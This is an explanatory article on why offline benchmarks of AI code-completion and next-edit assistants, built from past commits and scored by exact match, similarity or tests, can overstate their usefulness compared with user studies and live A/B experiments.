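# Why offline benchmarks of AI code-editing assistants can overstate their usefulness, and what realistic evaluation would need

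## How code-editing assistants are tested on past commits

AI code-editing assistants use a language model to propose or make changes to source code. Researchers and vendors measure them mostly by offline evaluation, which means scoring an assistant on stored data, with no developer using it. The data usually come from completed programming work. The tester restores an earlier state of the code, asks the assistant for a change, and then either compares the result with what the developer did or runs tests on it.

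A good score on such a test shows that the assistant can often reproduce finished work at a moment and in a context chosen by the tester. A developer in the middle of a job wants a useful change at the right time, with few wrong ones to read and reject. Offline scores can overstate how well an assistant does that, and occasionally understate it. The size of the error depends on how the tester turns a finished change into a question and scores the answer.

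### Commits, diffs and hunks

Most of the stored data come from Git, the program most software projects use to record their history. Git's glossary defines a commit as "a single point in the Git history", meaning a saved state of the whole project. A diff lists the lines that differ between two states. An edit hunk is one contiguous block of changed lines, and a commit's changes consist of one or more hunks.

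Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits*, take a small example from the database TiDB. A developer wanted the function `renewWithCapacity`, which creates a container for data, to accept one more input, a maximum size. The commit has four hunks in two files. One adds the new parameter to the function's first line, and another, just below, uses it inside the function. The other two add a value at places where the rest of the program calls the function. Here is the hunk in the second file, with a minus sign before the old line and a plus sign before the new one:

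```
- newChk := renewWithCapacity(r.c, 1)
+ newChk := renewWithCapacity(r.c, 1, 1)
```

The commit doesn't record which of the four hunks the developer wrote first. Even the division into hunks depends partly on the comparison program. The GNU manual for `diff`, the classic comparison program, gives an example in which a file's three lines are reordered. The same change can appear as a deletion and an addition or as two replacements, depending on which line the program treats as unchanged.

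### Four kinds of help

Completion at the cursor continues the code the developer is typing. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, displays it as dimmed "ghost text", which the developer accepts with the Tab key. In a next edit suggestion, the assistant proposes the change it expects the developer to want next, without being asked, and gives both the location and the new code. After the TiDB developer added the parameter, for instance, an assistant could point to a line that calls the function and offer the extra value. For an edit on instruction, the developer describes the change in words, often in a small chat box inside the editor.

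Given one request, a coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can research a project, plan a change, make it on a separate branch and open a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review before merging it.

The tester has to invent different inputs for each kind of assistance. A completion test needs a cursor position. A next-edit test needs a point partway through the work and a history of recent changes, because the assistant has no other clue to what the developer wants. A test of instructed edits or agents needs a written request, and its wording may reveal more or less of the answer.

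### From commit to test item

To run a next edit test on the TiDB commit, the tester restores the code as it stood before the commit, applies the hunk that adds the parameter, and hides the commit's other hunks. The model receives the resulting code, along with the applied hunk as "recent history", and has to produce one of the hidden hunks, such as the one in the second file. The tester then compares the output with the reference edit, which is the recorded human edit.

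Tests of this kind vary in how much the model has to do. In one, Liu and colleagues show the model a window of code with the lines to change already marked, plus three other hunks from the same commit, and ask only for the new text. In another, they randomly choose a target hunk and up to two background hunks, then apply the background hunks and leave the rest of the commit undone to imitate a half-finished commit. The imitation is loose because a random selection may not match any state the developer's code was ever in.

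In *Next Edit Prediction*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 210 commits from popular GitHub projects, thirty in each of seven programming languages. They accepted only commits with no deletions and at least two hunks, each at most five lines long and all within 80 lines of one another, then picked the final set by hand. When they applied the same rules to their training data, 3,955 of 154,019 commits remained, under 3%. This filtering produces clean items, but they represent a narrow range of programming work, and every one has a further edit to find. The benchmark also assumes that developers work from the top of a file to the bottom, which Lu and colleagues list as a limitation. Any single recorded sequence of edits leaves out the other orders in which a developer could have done the work.

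*NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a next edit system at the Chinese company Ant Group and a test set that includes cases where the assistant should hold back. The test set has 1,000 items for each of four language categories. In half of them, the next edit happens somewhere else in the code. In the other half, the developer stays in the same place or stops, so the right answer is to suggest no jump. Claude 4, with no special training for the task, found the right place in 67.0% of the first group but held back in only 9.6% of the second. If the test set had contained only the first group, an assistant that interrupts almost constantly would have looked fairly good.

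GitHub's engineers first trained their next edit model on internal pull requests, according to their 2025 post. Pull requests show the final state of a change, but not the order of edits or the abandoned attempts, and they include almost no cases where the code should be left alone. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than a model without this training, so the team recorded volunteers' editing sessions. Although this example concerns training data, test items taken from finished changes lack the same information.

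### Exact match, similarity, location and tests

Exact match is the strictest score. An answer scores 1 if it is identical to the reference edit and 0 otherwise. In the TiDB example, an answer that used a named constant equal to 1 would score 0, even though the program would behave identically.

Edit similarity gives partial credit. *RepoCoder* (2023) and *Completion by Comprehension* (2025) both define it as

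$$ES = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(\hat{y}, y)}{\max(|\hat{y}|, |y|)}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's text, $y$ is the reference, the bars denote length in characters, and Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The new TiDB line above has 38 characters and differs from the old line by three. A model that returned the old line untouched would therefore score 1 − 3/38, or 92%, for an edit it had not made, and the program would no longer compile. *Green AI* (2026) defends similarity scores on the ground that developers can adapt code that is nearly right. That is a fair point about long completions. For small edits it is much weaker, because most of the similarity comes from text that nobody wanted to change.

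BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short runs of words or symbols, usually one to four long, that the output shares with the reference, and penalises output that is too short. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that generated programs that behaved differently from the reference often had higher BLEU scores than those that behaved the same way, so a higher score does not reliably indicate correct code.

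When an assistant proposes places to edit, precision is the share of those places that are correct, and recall is the share of correct places that it proposed. After the first TiDB hunk, three places remain to be edited. If a model proposes one of them and, incorrectly, a line that calls the similarly named `newWithCapacity`, its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/3. Low precision interrupts the developer with wrong suggestions, while low recall leaves the developer to find the missing places.

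The alternative to comparing text is to run the code. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves, by passing all the tests, with a single attempt; pass@k allows k attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them passes. To reduce noise, testers generate a larger number n of attempts, count the c that pass, and estimate pass@k for each problem as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

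which for k = 1 is simply c/n. Tests accept the named constant that exact match rejects. But the project has to build and run, and the tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, a limit that matters for SWE-bench, the well-known benchmark of coding agents.

Lu and colleagues could not run their code because it came from too many projects with complicated dependencies, so they used four other scores. Partial match, unlike exact match, accepts the recorded edit even when the model makes other edits too. Position match requires only that the edit be in the right place, and an LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. The same answers from Claude 4 Sonnet scored 46.67% on exact match, 68.57% on partial match, 80.00% on position match and 65.24% from the judge. Lu and colleagues take the judge's correlation with the matching scores as a sign that it grades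 much as a person would, but they report no human grades to compare it with.

The scores of the system that Chen and colleagues deployed vary even more. In test items where the next edit was elsewhere, it predicted the location correctly 75.6% of the time. Its new code matched the reference exactly in 27.7% of cases, but its average edit similarity was 91.36%, roughly what one would expect for small edits from the TiDB arithmetic. The model that writes the code receives the true location as input, so the 27.7% figure excludes location errors. If the two kinds of error were independent, the system would get both location and code right about 21% of the time.

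Vendors still build tests this way. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a benchmark of recorded workspaces. A suggestion that matches a stored reference gets that reference's score, and an LLM judge grades any other suggestion.

### Offline evaluations, user studies and online evaluations

In *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems*, Borst and Sobernig (2026) reviewed how researchers evaluated code-editing assistants in peer-reviewed publications from 2017 to 2024. They counted the types of evaluation used in 405 publications and analysed in depth the 92 whose main subject was evaluation. Many publications used two types, so the counts total 497.

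| Type | What happens | What it can detect | Main cost | Share of the 497 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | A program scores output on stored data | Agreement with a reference, passing tests | Finding or building good data | 70.0% |
| Offline evaluation with human involvement | People judge stored output or help create the data, but do not use the assistant live | Perceived correctness and readability | Raters' time | 17.3% |
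| User study | Participants do set tasks with the assistant | Completion time, errors, reactions to suggestions | Recruitment, pay and setup, for few people and tasks | 11.1% |
| Online evaluation | Developers use the assistant in their own work | Acceptance of suggestions, behaviour over long periods | A working product and willing users; hard to repeat | 1.6% |

The last row amounts to about eight evaluations. Over the period, the odds that a study used a user study or an online evaluation fell by 14.6% a year (95% confidence interval about 2% to 26%). The yearly number of publications rose from 10 to 157, so the number of such studies may still have grown. The review excludes company reports outside peer-reviewed venues, where vendors publish much of their live testing, so the 1.6% figure describes academic research more than the industry.

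BLEU was the most common metric in the 92 publications, used 15 times, compared with 11 for pass@k. Borst and Sobernig call this surprising, given the evidence that BLEU is a poor proxy for quality. They add that up to six variants of BLEU give different scores for the same data. Acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept, appeared six times.

Researchers have good reasons to prefer offline tests. The tests are cheap and need no users, and a researcher can rerun them with one setting changed or compare dozens of systems on identical inputs. Controlled studies with users are hard to design because people differ in skill and learn as they go, and harder still because language models may answer the same request differently each time. Borst and Sobernig also suggest that the field is young and that studies with users may follow.

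Chen and colleagues report acceptance rates of 43.44% for edits and 51.55% for locations in a live service with over 20,000 developers. To make up for the small size of each suggestion, they multiplied the raw rates, about 24% and 28%, by 1.84, the average number of lines per accepted suggestion. A rate adjusted this way could exceed 100%, and it is not comparable with an ordinary acceptance rate.

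Product developers can use these types of evaluation in sequence. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month. It first runs them through offline tests, then has its own and Microsoft's engineers use them in daily work, and finally puts the most promising into A/B experiments, online evaluations that randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare their behaviour. No company could try every candidate on its customers, but a model that the offline tests wrongly reject never reaches customers. Errors in offline scores therefore affect which models are available to choose from, even when A/B experiments determine the final choice.

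## Code completion: committed code against recorded editor sessions

Code completion is the oldest of these kinds of help, and the first for which researchers compared offline tests with records of real use. Most of these comparisons predate 2023 and concern models far weaker than today's. Those older models usually completed a single word, such as the name of a method (a function that belongs to an object). Their accuracy figures are out of date, but the causes of the gap between offline results and real use are less so, because testers still create test questions by removing parts of finished code.

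### Replaying a developer's changes

Completion menus once listed their candidates alphabetically. Robbes and Lanza (2010), in *Improving Code Completion with Program History*, give the example of a Java button object with more than 400 methods, 22 of which begin with "remove". They wanted to rank candidates by what the programmer had recently changed, but a finished program holds no record of that. They already had recordings from earlier research on how software evolves, made with SpyWare, an extension they had built for the Squeak programming environment to record each change as the developer made it. To test a completion engine, they replayed a recording from the beginning, called the engine at every step and compared its suggestions with what the developer had written.

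In *On the Evaluation of Recommender Systems with Recorded Interactions*, Robbes describes scoring a completion engine against recorded editor sessions. Wherever the developer had added a method call, the test program gave the engine the first two letters of the name, then the first three, and so on up to eight. The engine could return ten candidates, and it scored higher for placing the right name near the top and for needing fewer letters. The recordings covered eight small and medium-sized systems and more than three years of development. Robbes notes that version-control history is coarser than these recordings but more convenient, because so much of it already exists.

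A replay restores the code as it stood at each moment, but it requests a completion at every method call, including those the developer would have typed without help. The recorded edits also stay the same whatever the engine suggests. Robbes and Lanza treated replay as half of an evaluation, using it to choose among algorithms. They then released a tool to programmers and surveyed them after they had worked with it.

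Researchers usually take a shortcut and test code recommenders on artificial queries cut from released code. *Evaluating the Evaluations of Code Recommender Systems* (Proksch, Amann and colleagues, 2016) compared the results of several kinds of artificial query with those of 7,157 real queries for a system that recommends method calls. The real queries were extracted from 6,189 fine-grained development histories. The changing context of real work had a major effect on prediction quality, and artificial queries seldom reproduced it.

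A small example shows why. Suppose a tester takes this finished Python code and hides one name:

```
f = open("notes.txt", "w")
f.____("done")
f.close()
```

Many recommenders of that period described a position in the code by the other methods called on the same object, then looked for similar positions in their training data. Here the recommender has the later call to `close` and the text argument of the missing method, so `write` is easy to guess. When the developer typed that line, the text and the call to `close` probably did not exist yet, and several other methods would have been reasonable. Hiding everything after the cursor removes only part of this advantage, because developers also go back and add code above lines they have already written.

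### The names developers ask for

Even with the code in the right state, a benchmark can test the wrong completions. *When Code Completion Fails* (Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues, 2019) studied 15,245 completions that 66 developers had accepted in Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment. It compared them with artificial completions, made by removing other pieces of code at random from the same saved files. When any symbol could be removed, 57% of the artificial completions were punctuation, while none of the real ones were. Removing only names made the test more realistic, but the real completions still involved method calls much more often. More than a quarter of the real completions were calls to methods in the developer's own project, which many completion tools of the time could not suggest.

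Their main score was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which rewards a model for putting the right answer near the top of its list:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $r_i$ is the position of the correct answer to question $i$. A correct answer in first place scores 1, in second place 1/2, and so on.

The best model predicted each name from the five preceding words and symbols. It used counts from a large body of other code, along with names from the current file, recently edited files and earlier completions. Its MRR was 67.4% on randomly chosen names and 43.5% on the names developers had asked for. A version without the local information scored nearly the same on both sets, 15.8% and 14.9%.

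Both tests used the same files in the same state, so unfinished code cannot explain the drop. The drop probably occurs because randomly chosen names tend to appear elsewhere in the file, where the model can copy them, while developers turn to the menu more often for names they have not just used. Matching the mix of word types would not fix the problem, because method calls alone were more than twice as easy for the best model in the artificial test as in the real one.

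Half of the real completions took under a second, but the slowest tenth accounted for more than half of all the time developers spent in the completion menu. On completions that took longer than about three seconds, the best model's MRR was only 19%. A test that weights every completion equally is therefore a poor measure of how well a model performs where developers most need help.

The recordings are also biased. Developers accepted a suggestion in about 24% of nearly 200,000 recorded completion events, cancelled in 20%, and kept typing in the rest. Only accepted completions came with a known answer, so the study leaves out the cases in which Visual Studio had nothing useful to offer. If those cases were harder, as seems likely, the 43.5% figure is still too favourable.

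### A test that favoured the wrong training data

Inflated scores do little harm if they are inflated equally for every model, since tool developers mostly want to know which model is better. At Facebook, however, a test on committed code ranked models incorrectly.

Aye, Kim and Li (2020), in *Learning Autocompletion from Real-World Datasets*, trained identical models on three kinds of data from the company's programmers: files from the code repository, snapshots recorded whenever a programmer saved a file, and completions that programmers had accepted, with the code around them. They tested the models on committed code and on logged completions that they had kept out of training. They also ran A/B experiments in which the models ranked suggestions for thousands of programmers. These are the results for the transformer, the kind of neural network on which today's language models are built:

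| Training data | Right first guess, committed code | Right first guess, logged completions | Suggestions accepted per day, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed code | 46.2% | 20.3% | Baseline |
| Logged completions | 31.9% | 33.1% | +6.2% (p = 0.04) |
| File-save snapshots | 32.3% | 19.3% | +0.7% (p = 0.82) |

On committed code, the model trained on committed code led the model trained on logged completions by 14 percentage points. On logged completions, it trailed by 13 points. Programmers also accepted fewer of its suggestions, so a team that tested only on committed code would have shipped the worse model.

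Training on logged completions raised offline accuracy on real requests by more than 60% in relative terms, but in live use programmers accepted only about one more suggestion a day (19.2 instead of 18.1). The evidence for that live gain is also weaker than the p-value implies, because Aye and colleagues ran each experiment until it reached at least 90% confidence. Stopping once a result reaches a threshold makes a chance difference more likely to look real. A parallel experiment with a simpler model gave a similar gain of 5.7% (p = 0.094).

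They looked in the data for the cause of the mismatch. Names in accepted completions were 12% longer on average than names in committed code, presumably because programmers don't need completion for very short names like `i`. Code that was still being edited compiled less often and contained more debugging and logging. Recency did not seem to matter, since a model trained only on recently modified files reached just 20.6% on logged completions. The file-save snapshots did not help either, but they are a poor test of whether unfinished code matters, because most of the code in any snapshot is code the programmer was not working on.

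In a follow-up, *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2021) focused more on unfinished code. They recorded the cursor's position along with the file to identify the part being written. A model trained on this data predicted 39.7% of logged completions correctly, compared with 34.8% for one trained on committed files. Adding logged completions to the training data raised accuracy from 39.7% to 41.9%.

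Zhou and colleagues tested three such improvements in A/B experiments, and programmers accepted 3.9%, 6.6% and 3.6% more completions per day. These experiments also ran until they reached significance. Still, the offline and A/B results agreed in direction for all three pairs of models, which is decent evidence that a test built from logged completions can choose between models, even if it exaggerates the benefit.

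### IntelliCode's fall from 90% to 70%

The best-known figure of this period comes from IntelliCode, Microsoft's completion feature for Visual Studio and VS Code. In *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion*, Svyatkovskiy, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested their models on popular Python projects from GitHub. They measured recall at five, which is how often the correct name is among the top five suggestions. Their deployed model scored 90.23% offline and about 70% in use, so the share of lists without the correct name tripled, from roughly 10% to 30%.

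Svyatkovskiy and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between open-source code and their users' code, and between committed and partial code. They could not look at the users' code for privacy reasons, so they could not tell how much each difference contributed. Facebook's results suggest that a large drop can occur without the first difference, since the training data, test data and users all came from one company.

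Svyatkovskiy and colleagues add that models that do better offline also do better online, citing the Facebook work and their own deployment. The Facebook results only partly support this. The transformer beat the simpler model on both committed code and logged completions, but when the models differed in their training data, the test on committed code reversed the order. Offline rankings are most reliable when the models differ in ways unrelated to how the test was made.

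### Ranking suggestions at JetBrains

In *All You Need Is Logs*, Bibaev, Golubev and colleagues at JetBrains (2022) used logs of real use to train a small model that reorders the completion menu in PyCharm, one of the company's programming environments. The training data came from 54,540 completion sessions in one week of 2020. They tested the model on 72,131 sessions from the following week, by different users. It put the right word first in 87.0% of the lists, compared with 76.1% for the hand-written rules it replaced.

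In an A/B experiment with 477 users, the number of characters typed per session fell from 2.073 to 1.832. The share of sessions in which a developer picked a word from the menu rose from 24.7% to 29.2%, but this did not meet the team's significance threshold (p = 0.018, against a limit of 0.01). The offline gain of 11 points therefore corresponded to about a quarter of a keystroke saved per session, and perhaps somewhat more use of the menu.

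The model put the right word first 87% of the time offline, but developers picked from the menu in only 29% of live sessions. The labels treat a word as correct whether the developer selected it or typed it out in full while it was in the list, so even an offline test on real logs can count a suggestion as a success when the developer ignored it. In the live experiment, 34.6% of sessions with the new model ended with the developer typing out a listed word. About 36% ended with a cancellation or a word that was not in the list, and these sessions have no correct answer to test against.

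JetBrains later removed another source of error by testing the whole product rather than the model alone. *Full Line Code Completion* (2024) describes an offline test that automatically starts the programming environment and requests completions at fixed positions in stored projects, so the results include the effects of caching and filtering. However, the tester still chooses the positions, and no programmer is there to accept or ignore the suggestions.

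### Acceptance rate and the ratio of completed code

Live experiments usually measure success by acceptance rate. The main evidence for this measure comes from GitHub. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users with four weeks of usage data. Of the measures they tried, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with how productive the users felt.

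That correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation between users. Measures of whether accepted code survived had slightly weaker correlations. For example, the correlation was 0.17 for the share of displayed suggestions that developers accepted and left unchanged for ten minutes. This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who suggest that a developer may value a suggestion as a template to rework. If so, exact-match scores understate the usefulness of assistants that offer good templates.

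Developers can also feel productive without being so. Ziegler and colleagues cite a small study in which developers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster than with an older tool. They also point out that a company could raise the acceptance rate by splitting each suggestion in half and offering the halves in sequence, which would turn one acceptance into two.

The rate also depends on who is working. Among American users it was 21.2% in working hours and 23.5% at weekends, mostly because different people, perhaps with different projects, were programming then. A company that compares this month's rate with last month's may be measuring a change in its users. Randomly assigning users in an A/B experiment avoids this problem.

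JetBrains prefers the ratio of completed code, which is the share of all characters written that completion inserts. *Context Composing for Full Line Code Completion* (2024) reports that in an A/B experiment in autumn 2023, this ratio was 1.5 times as high for users with full-line completion as for users with standard completion only. The ratio is harder to inflate by splitting suggestions, but it doesn't account for the time developers spend reading suggestions they reject.

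The acceptance rate can rise while the number of accepted suggestions falls. Suppose a developer sees 100 suggestions and accepts 30. If a filter had hidden 40 of them, including five that the developer accepted, the developer would have accepted 25 of 60, and the acceptance rate would have been 42% instead of 30%. Whether the filter is an improvement depends on how much the other 35 hidden suggestions would have distracted the developer, which neither measure includes.

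### Deciding when to show a completion

The measures conflicted in practice in a recent JetBrains study, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026). The study added two small models to a large language model that writes the completions. A trigger model uses signals such as typing speed to decide whether to request a completion, and a filter model decides whether to show the result. The reason for adding them was that only 31% of requests led to a displayed suggestion and developers accepted only 31% of those, so about nine in ten requests produced nothing that anyone used.

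De Moor and colleagues replayed logged completions offline and calculated what would have happened if the models had blocked some of them. Most of the predicted effects appeared in A/B experiments, at least in direction. The filter raised the acceptance rate by a relative 46.5% for Java, 32.9% for Python and 47.6% for Kotlin. Users also explicitly dismissed a smaller share of suggestions, though the drop was statistically significant only for Java. The ratio of completed code fell by 10% to 14%, as the offline results had suggested. None of those declines was significant, but with 157 to 278 users per language, the experiments could easily have missed a real loss. The live filter also applied some fixed rules, such as hiding code that would not compile, so the gains were not due to the model alone.

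de Moor and colleagues justify acceptance rate partly by saying that it correlates strongly with perceived productivity. They cite Ziegler and colleagues, whose figure of 0.24 is a weak correlation by most standards.

The test of the trigger model covered about 3,500 Kotlin users, all of whom also had the filter. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7% and the ratio of completed code fell by 2.4%. The model blocked around 20% of the requests that reached it, but the number of completions generated per user fell by 13.8%, a smaller reduction than expected.

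The shortfall arises because completion events are not independent. Blocking a request in a stored log removes one event and leaves the rest unchanged, but in an editor, a developer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, and the next few characters can trigger another request. If the model lets through 80% of requests and the number that get through is still 86.2% of the former total, there must have been about 8% more requests than before (0.862 / 0.80 ≈ 1.08). The log cannot contain those extra requests because the blocking caused them.

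The same problem affects the estimate that nine in ten requests are wasted. That estimate assumes that the accepted completions would still have come at the same moments, to the same developers, if the others had never appeared. The problem also affects the statistics. A thousand completions from one person contain less information than one completion from each of a thousand people, so de Moor and colleagues calculated significance by resampling whole users instead of single completions.

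In offline tests, a transformer that could read the surrounding code blocked more completions than the simpler models, with a smaller reduction in the amount of code completed. JetBrains could not test it on users for two reasons that an offline accuracy score does not reflect: there was a risk of leaking private code, and JetBrains could not guarantee a fast enough response on every customer's computer.

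## One commit scored step by step: the bias of a single recorded path

A test built from recorded code can recreate the code as it stood at the right moment and still contain only one continuation, the one the developer happened to write. This is a bigger problem for next edit suggestions than for completion at the cursor, because the assistant also has to choose where to edit. *EditFlow* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works through a real commit, small enough to score by hand, to the terminal program kitty.

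### Eight hunks and 40,320 orders

The kitty program keeps a history of the tabs and windows that have been active. When the user chose an option called `--keep-focus`, the program switched windows by itself, and those switches ended up in the history along with the user's own. Commit c4c62c15 fixes this by passing a new parameter, `for_keep_focus`, along a chain of function calls. Here is the hunk in the file `launch.py`, where the chain begins, with dots in place of an input that stays the same:

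```
- boss.set_active_window(active, ...)
+ boss.set_active_window(active, ..., for_keep_focus=True)
```

The function that this line calls must now accept the parameter, so one hunk changes its signature (the line that lists its inputs) and another changes its body. The change then splits into two branches, with three more hunks for setting the active window and two for a function called `set_active_tab()`. In total, the commit has eight hunks in four files.

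Eight hunks can come in 8! = 40,320 orders. If the developer starts in `launch.py`, seven hunks remain. Liu and colleagues judge that only two of these, the signature and the body of the called function, follow naturally at that point. The other five make little sense until the parameter exists.

Suppose also that a log shows the developer changing the signature next. A strict test accepts only that edit, while a lenient one accepts any hunk of the commit that has not yet been applied.

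| Assistant's proposal after the first edit | Follows naturally? | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature of the called function | Yes | Right | Right |
| Body of the called function | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| `set_active_tab()`, further along the chain | No | Wrong | Right |
| `set_active_tab_idx()`, a similar name that needs no change | No | Wrong | Wrong |

The strict test scores the second proposal too low, and the lenient test scores the third too high. An assistant that picked at random from the seven missing hunks would score 100% on the lenient test, even though only two in seven of its suggestions (29%) would be well timed.

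Over the whole commit, the strict test rejects many natural edits. If each edit after the first has to follow from some earlier one, along the links that Liu and colleagues describe, 280 of the 5,040 orders that begin in `launch.py` are natural. The observed trajectory, the sequence that a developer actually made, is one of those 280. If a developer and an assistant both chose at random among the natural next edits, the assistant would match the recorded next edit only about 55% of the time, even though it never made a bad suggestion.

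Allowing several guesses helps somewhat. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model predicts a user's next editing request in a conversation. A sample counts as solved if any of the model's first k guesses covers everything in the user's actual request. Two guesses would be enough for the first step in kitty. Later in the commit, though, as many as five edits follow naturally, and an editor usually has room to show only one.

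Real assistants benefit from lenient scoring. Liu and colleagues tested Cursor, an AI code editor, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 25 commits whose natural orders people had labelled. Counting any missing hunk as right, 44% of Cursor's suggestions and 40% of Claude Code's were correct. Without the hunks that came too early, the figures were 29% and 30%. On the kitty commit, Claude Code jumped from `launch.py` to the `set_active_tab()` branch. When Cursor was tested after the signature and body were done, it correctly moved on to that branch but also proposed undoing the body edit.

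Even the lenient test can be too harsh, because it accepts only the developer's design. Saving the history before the call and restoring it afterwards might also have fixed the bug. An assistant that proposed this would score zero on both tests, since none of its edits appear in the commit.

Logs of real editing are not enough to determine which edit orders are acceptable. Liu and colleagues obtained edit sequences for 500 commits from a large technology company and used them to check a language model's judgements about order. They could count only the judgements that a recorded sequence contradicted. An order missing from the log might be just as good, and having employees redo the same job in every other order is hardly feasible.

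### Teacher forcing and compounding errors

To test the fifth edit of the kitty commit, the tester usually gives the model the original code with the first four recorded edits already made, whatever the model proposed at those steps. This method, called teacher forcing, replaces the model's own output with the recorded correct step before asking for the next one. The earlier test in which Liu and colleagues supplied three other hunks from the same commit works in a similar way.

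Take an assistant that gets each of kitty's seven remaining edits right 70% of the time, a figure chosen for illustration. With teacher forcing it scores 70%. If it worked alone, building on its own earlier edits, it would get all seven right with probability

$$0.7^7 \approx 0.082$$

or about 8%, provided that the errors are independent. On average it would make about two correct edits before its first mistake.

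Errors are probably not independent. If some commits are easy for the assistant and others impossible, as many as 70% of its runs could succeed with the same average success rate per step. If one mistake makes the next more likely, an uncorrected run would go worse than the calculation implies.

Developers rarely let next edit suggestions run unattended, though. Teacher forcing imitates a developer who rejects every wrong suggestion and makes the right edit instead, so 70% may be a fair estimate of how often the next suggestion is right. It doesn't account for the work of spotting and replacing the wrong suggestions, an average of 2.1 per commit in this illustration.

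That work can take a long time. In a user study by Liu and colleagues that included the kitty commit as a task, one participant spent more than ten seconds checking the assistant's suggestion at each of 13 locations, and more than 30 seconds at two of them. Participants who checked less carefully usually found the wrong edits only when they ran the tests, and one of these participants spent about 60% of the editing time debugging. The uncorrected run is more relevant to a coding agent, which applies its own edits without waiting for approval.

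The general theory of such errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound, so that the worst-case loss grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result as

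$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The expert is $\pi^*$, the program is $\hat{\pi}$, and $\varepsilon$ is the program's average error rate in the situations the expert encounters. A teacher-forced test measures this error rate, with the developer as the expert.

The argument behind the bound is short. Until its first mistake, the program has been in the same situations as the expert. The chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, its error rate at that step of the expert's runs. After the mistake it may go wrong at every remaining step, which costs at most $T$. Adding up over all the steps gives

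$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,T = T\cdot T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$$

because the error rates $\varepsilon_t$ sum to $T\varepsilon$.

With an error rate of 1% over seven steps, the bound is 0.49 mistakes, seven times the 0.07 you would expect from a teacher-forced test. With an error rate of 30%, the bound is 14.7, twice the number of steps, so it is useless as a forecast for the kitty illustration. Mistakes can still grow with the square of the number of steps, however. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. By the formula they give, a model that errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct makes about 0.27 mistakes over seven steps when it relies on its own output.

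*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared growth to an inability to recover from mistakes. Errors do less damage when recovery is possible. Ross and colleagues prove that if one wrong step, after which the expert takes over, adds at most $u$ to the total cost, then the extra cost of a run is at most $uT\varepsilon$. This bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps if $u$ stays small.

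In the kitty commit, changing `set_active_tab()` too early is easy to recover from, because that edit is needed anyway and the other edits can still follow. Adding the parameter to `set_active_tab_idx()` by mistake and then updating everything that calls it is much harder to recover from. Recovery then depends on a failing test or an attentive developer exposing the error before it spreads.

A teacher-forced score cannot be used directly as $\varepsilon$ in this second formula. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the program gets itself into, including those that follow its own mistakes, and a teacher-forced test contains no situations of that last kind. Replaying a whole commit does not necessarily add them. In the replay that Liu and colleagues use for *EditFlow*, the simulated developer applies only edits from the real commit. They acknowledge that this simplification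 may make their own method look more effective than it is.

### Moments when no edit is due

At every step of the kitty test, some hunk is still missing, so there is always an edit to find. Developers also spend time reading, thinking and typing half-finished lines. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* points out that even a correct edit can be unwanted at the time, and that the best response is sometimes no edit.

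Leaving out moments when no edit is due can raise an assistant's score considerably. Suppose an editing session has 1,000 moments, and an edit is due at 50 of them. The assistant makes a suggestion at all 50 and gets 35 right. It also interrupts with a suggestion at 95 of the other 950, or one in ten. A test that uses only the 50 moments scores it at 70%. But the developer sees 145 suggestions, and only 35 of them, or 24%, are right.

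In general, let $p$ be the share of moments when an edit is due, $c$ the share of those at which the assistant is right, and $f$ the rate at which it interrupts at other moments. If it always makes a suggestion when an edit is due, the share of its suggestions that are right is

$$\frac{pc}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The table keeps $c$ at 70% and $f$ at 10% and changes only how often an edit is due.

| Moments with an edit due, out of 1,000 | Right suggestions | All suggestions | Share right |
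|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 550 | 64% |
| 200 | 140 | 280 | 50% |
| 50 | 35 | 145 | 24% |
| 10 | 7 | 109 | 6% |

To predict what developers will see, the tester therefore has to add quiet moments to the test set, as Chen and colleagues did at Ant Group, and also weight the two kinds of moment by how often each occurs in real work.

Nobody has a reliable figure for that frequency, partly because it depends on what counts as a moment. As a rough guide, developers accepted about 6% to 10% of the completions generated in the JetBrains logs that de Moor and colleagues used, depending on the dataset. The share of moments when some completion would have been welcome was presumably higher, since developers also rejected bad completions at good moments.

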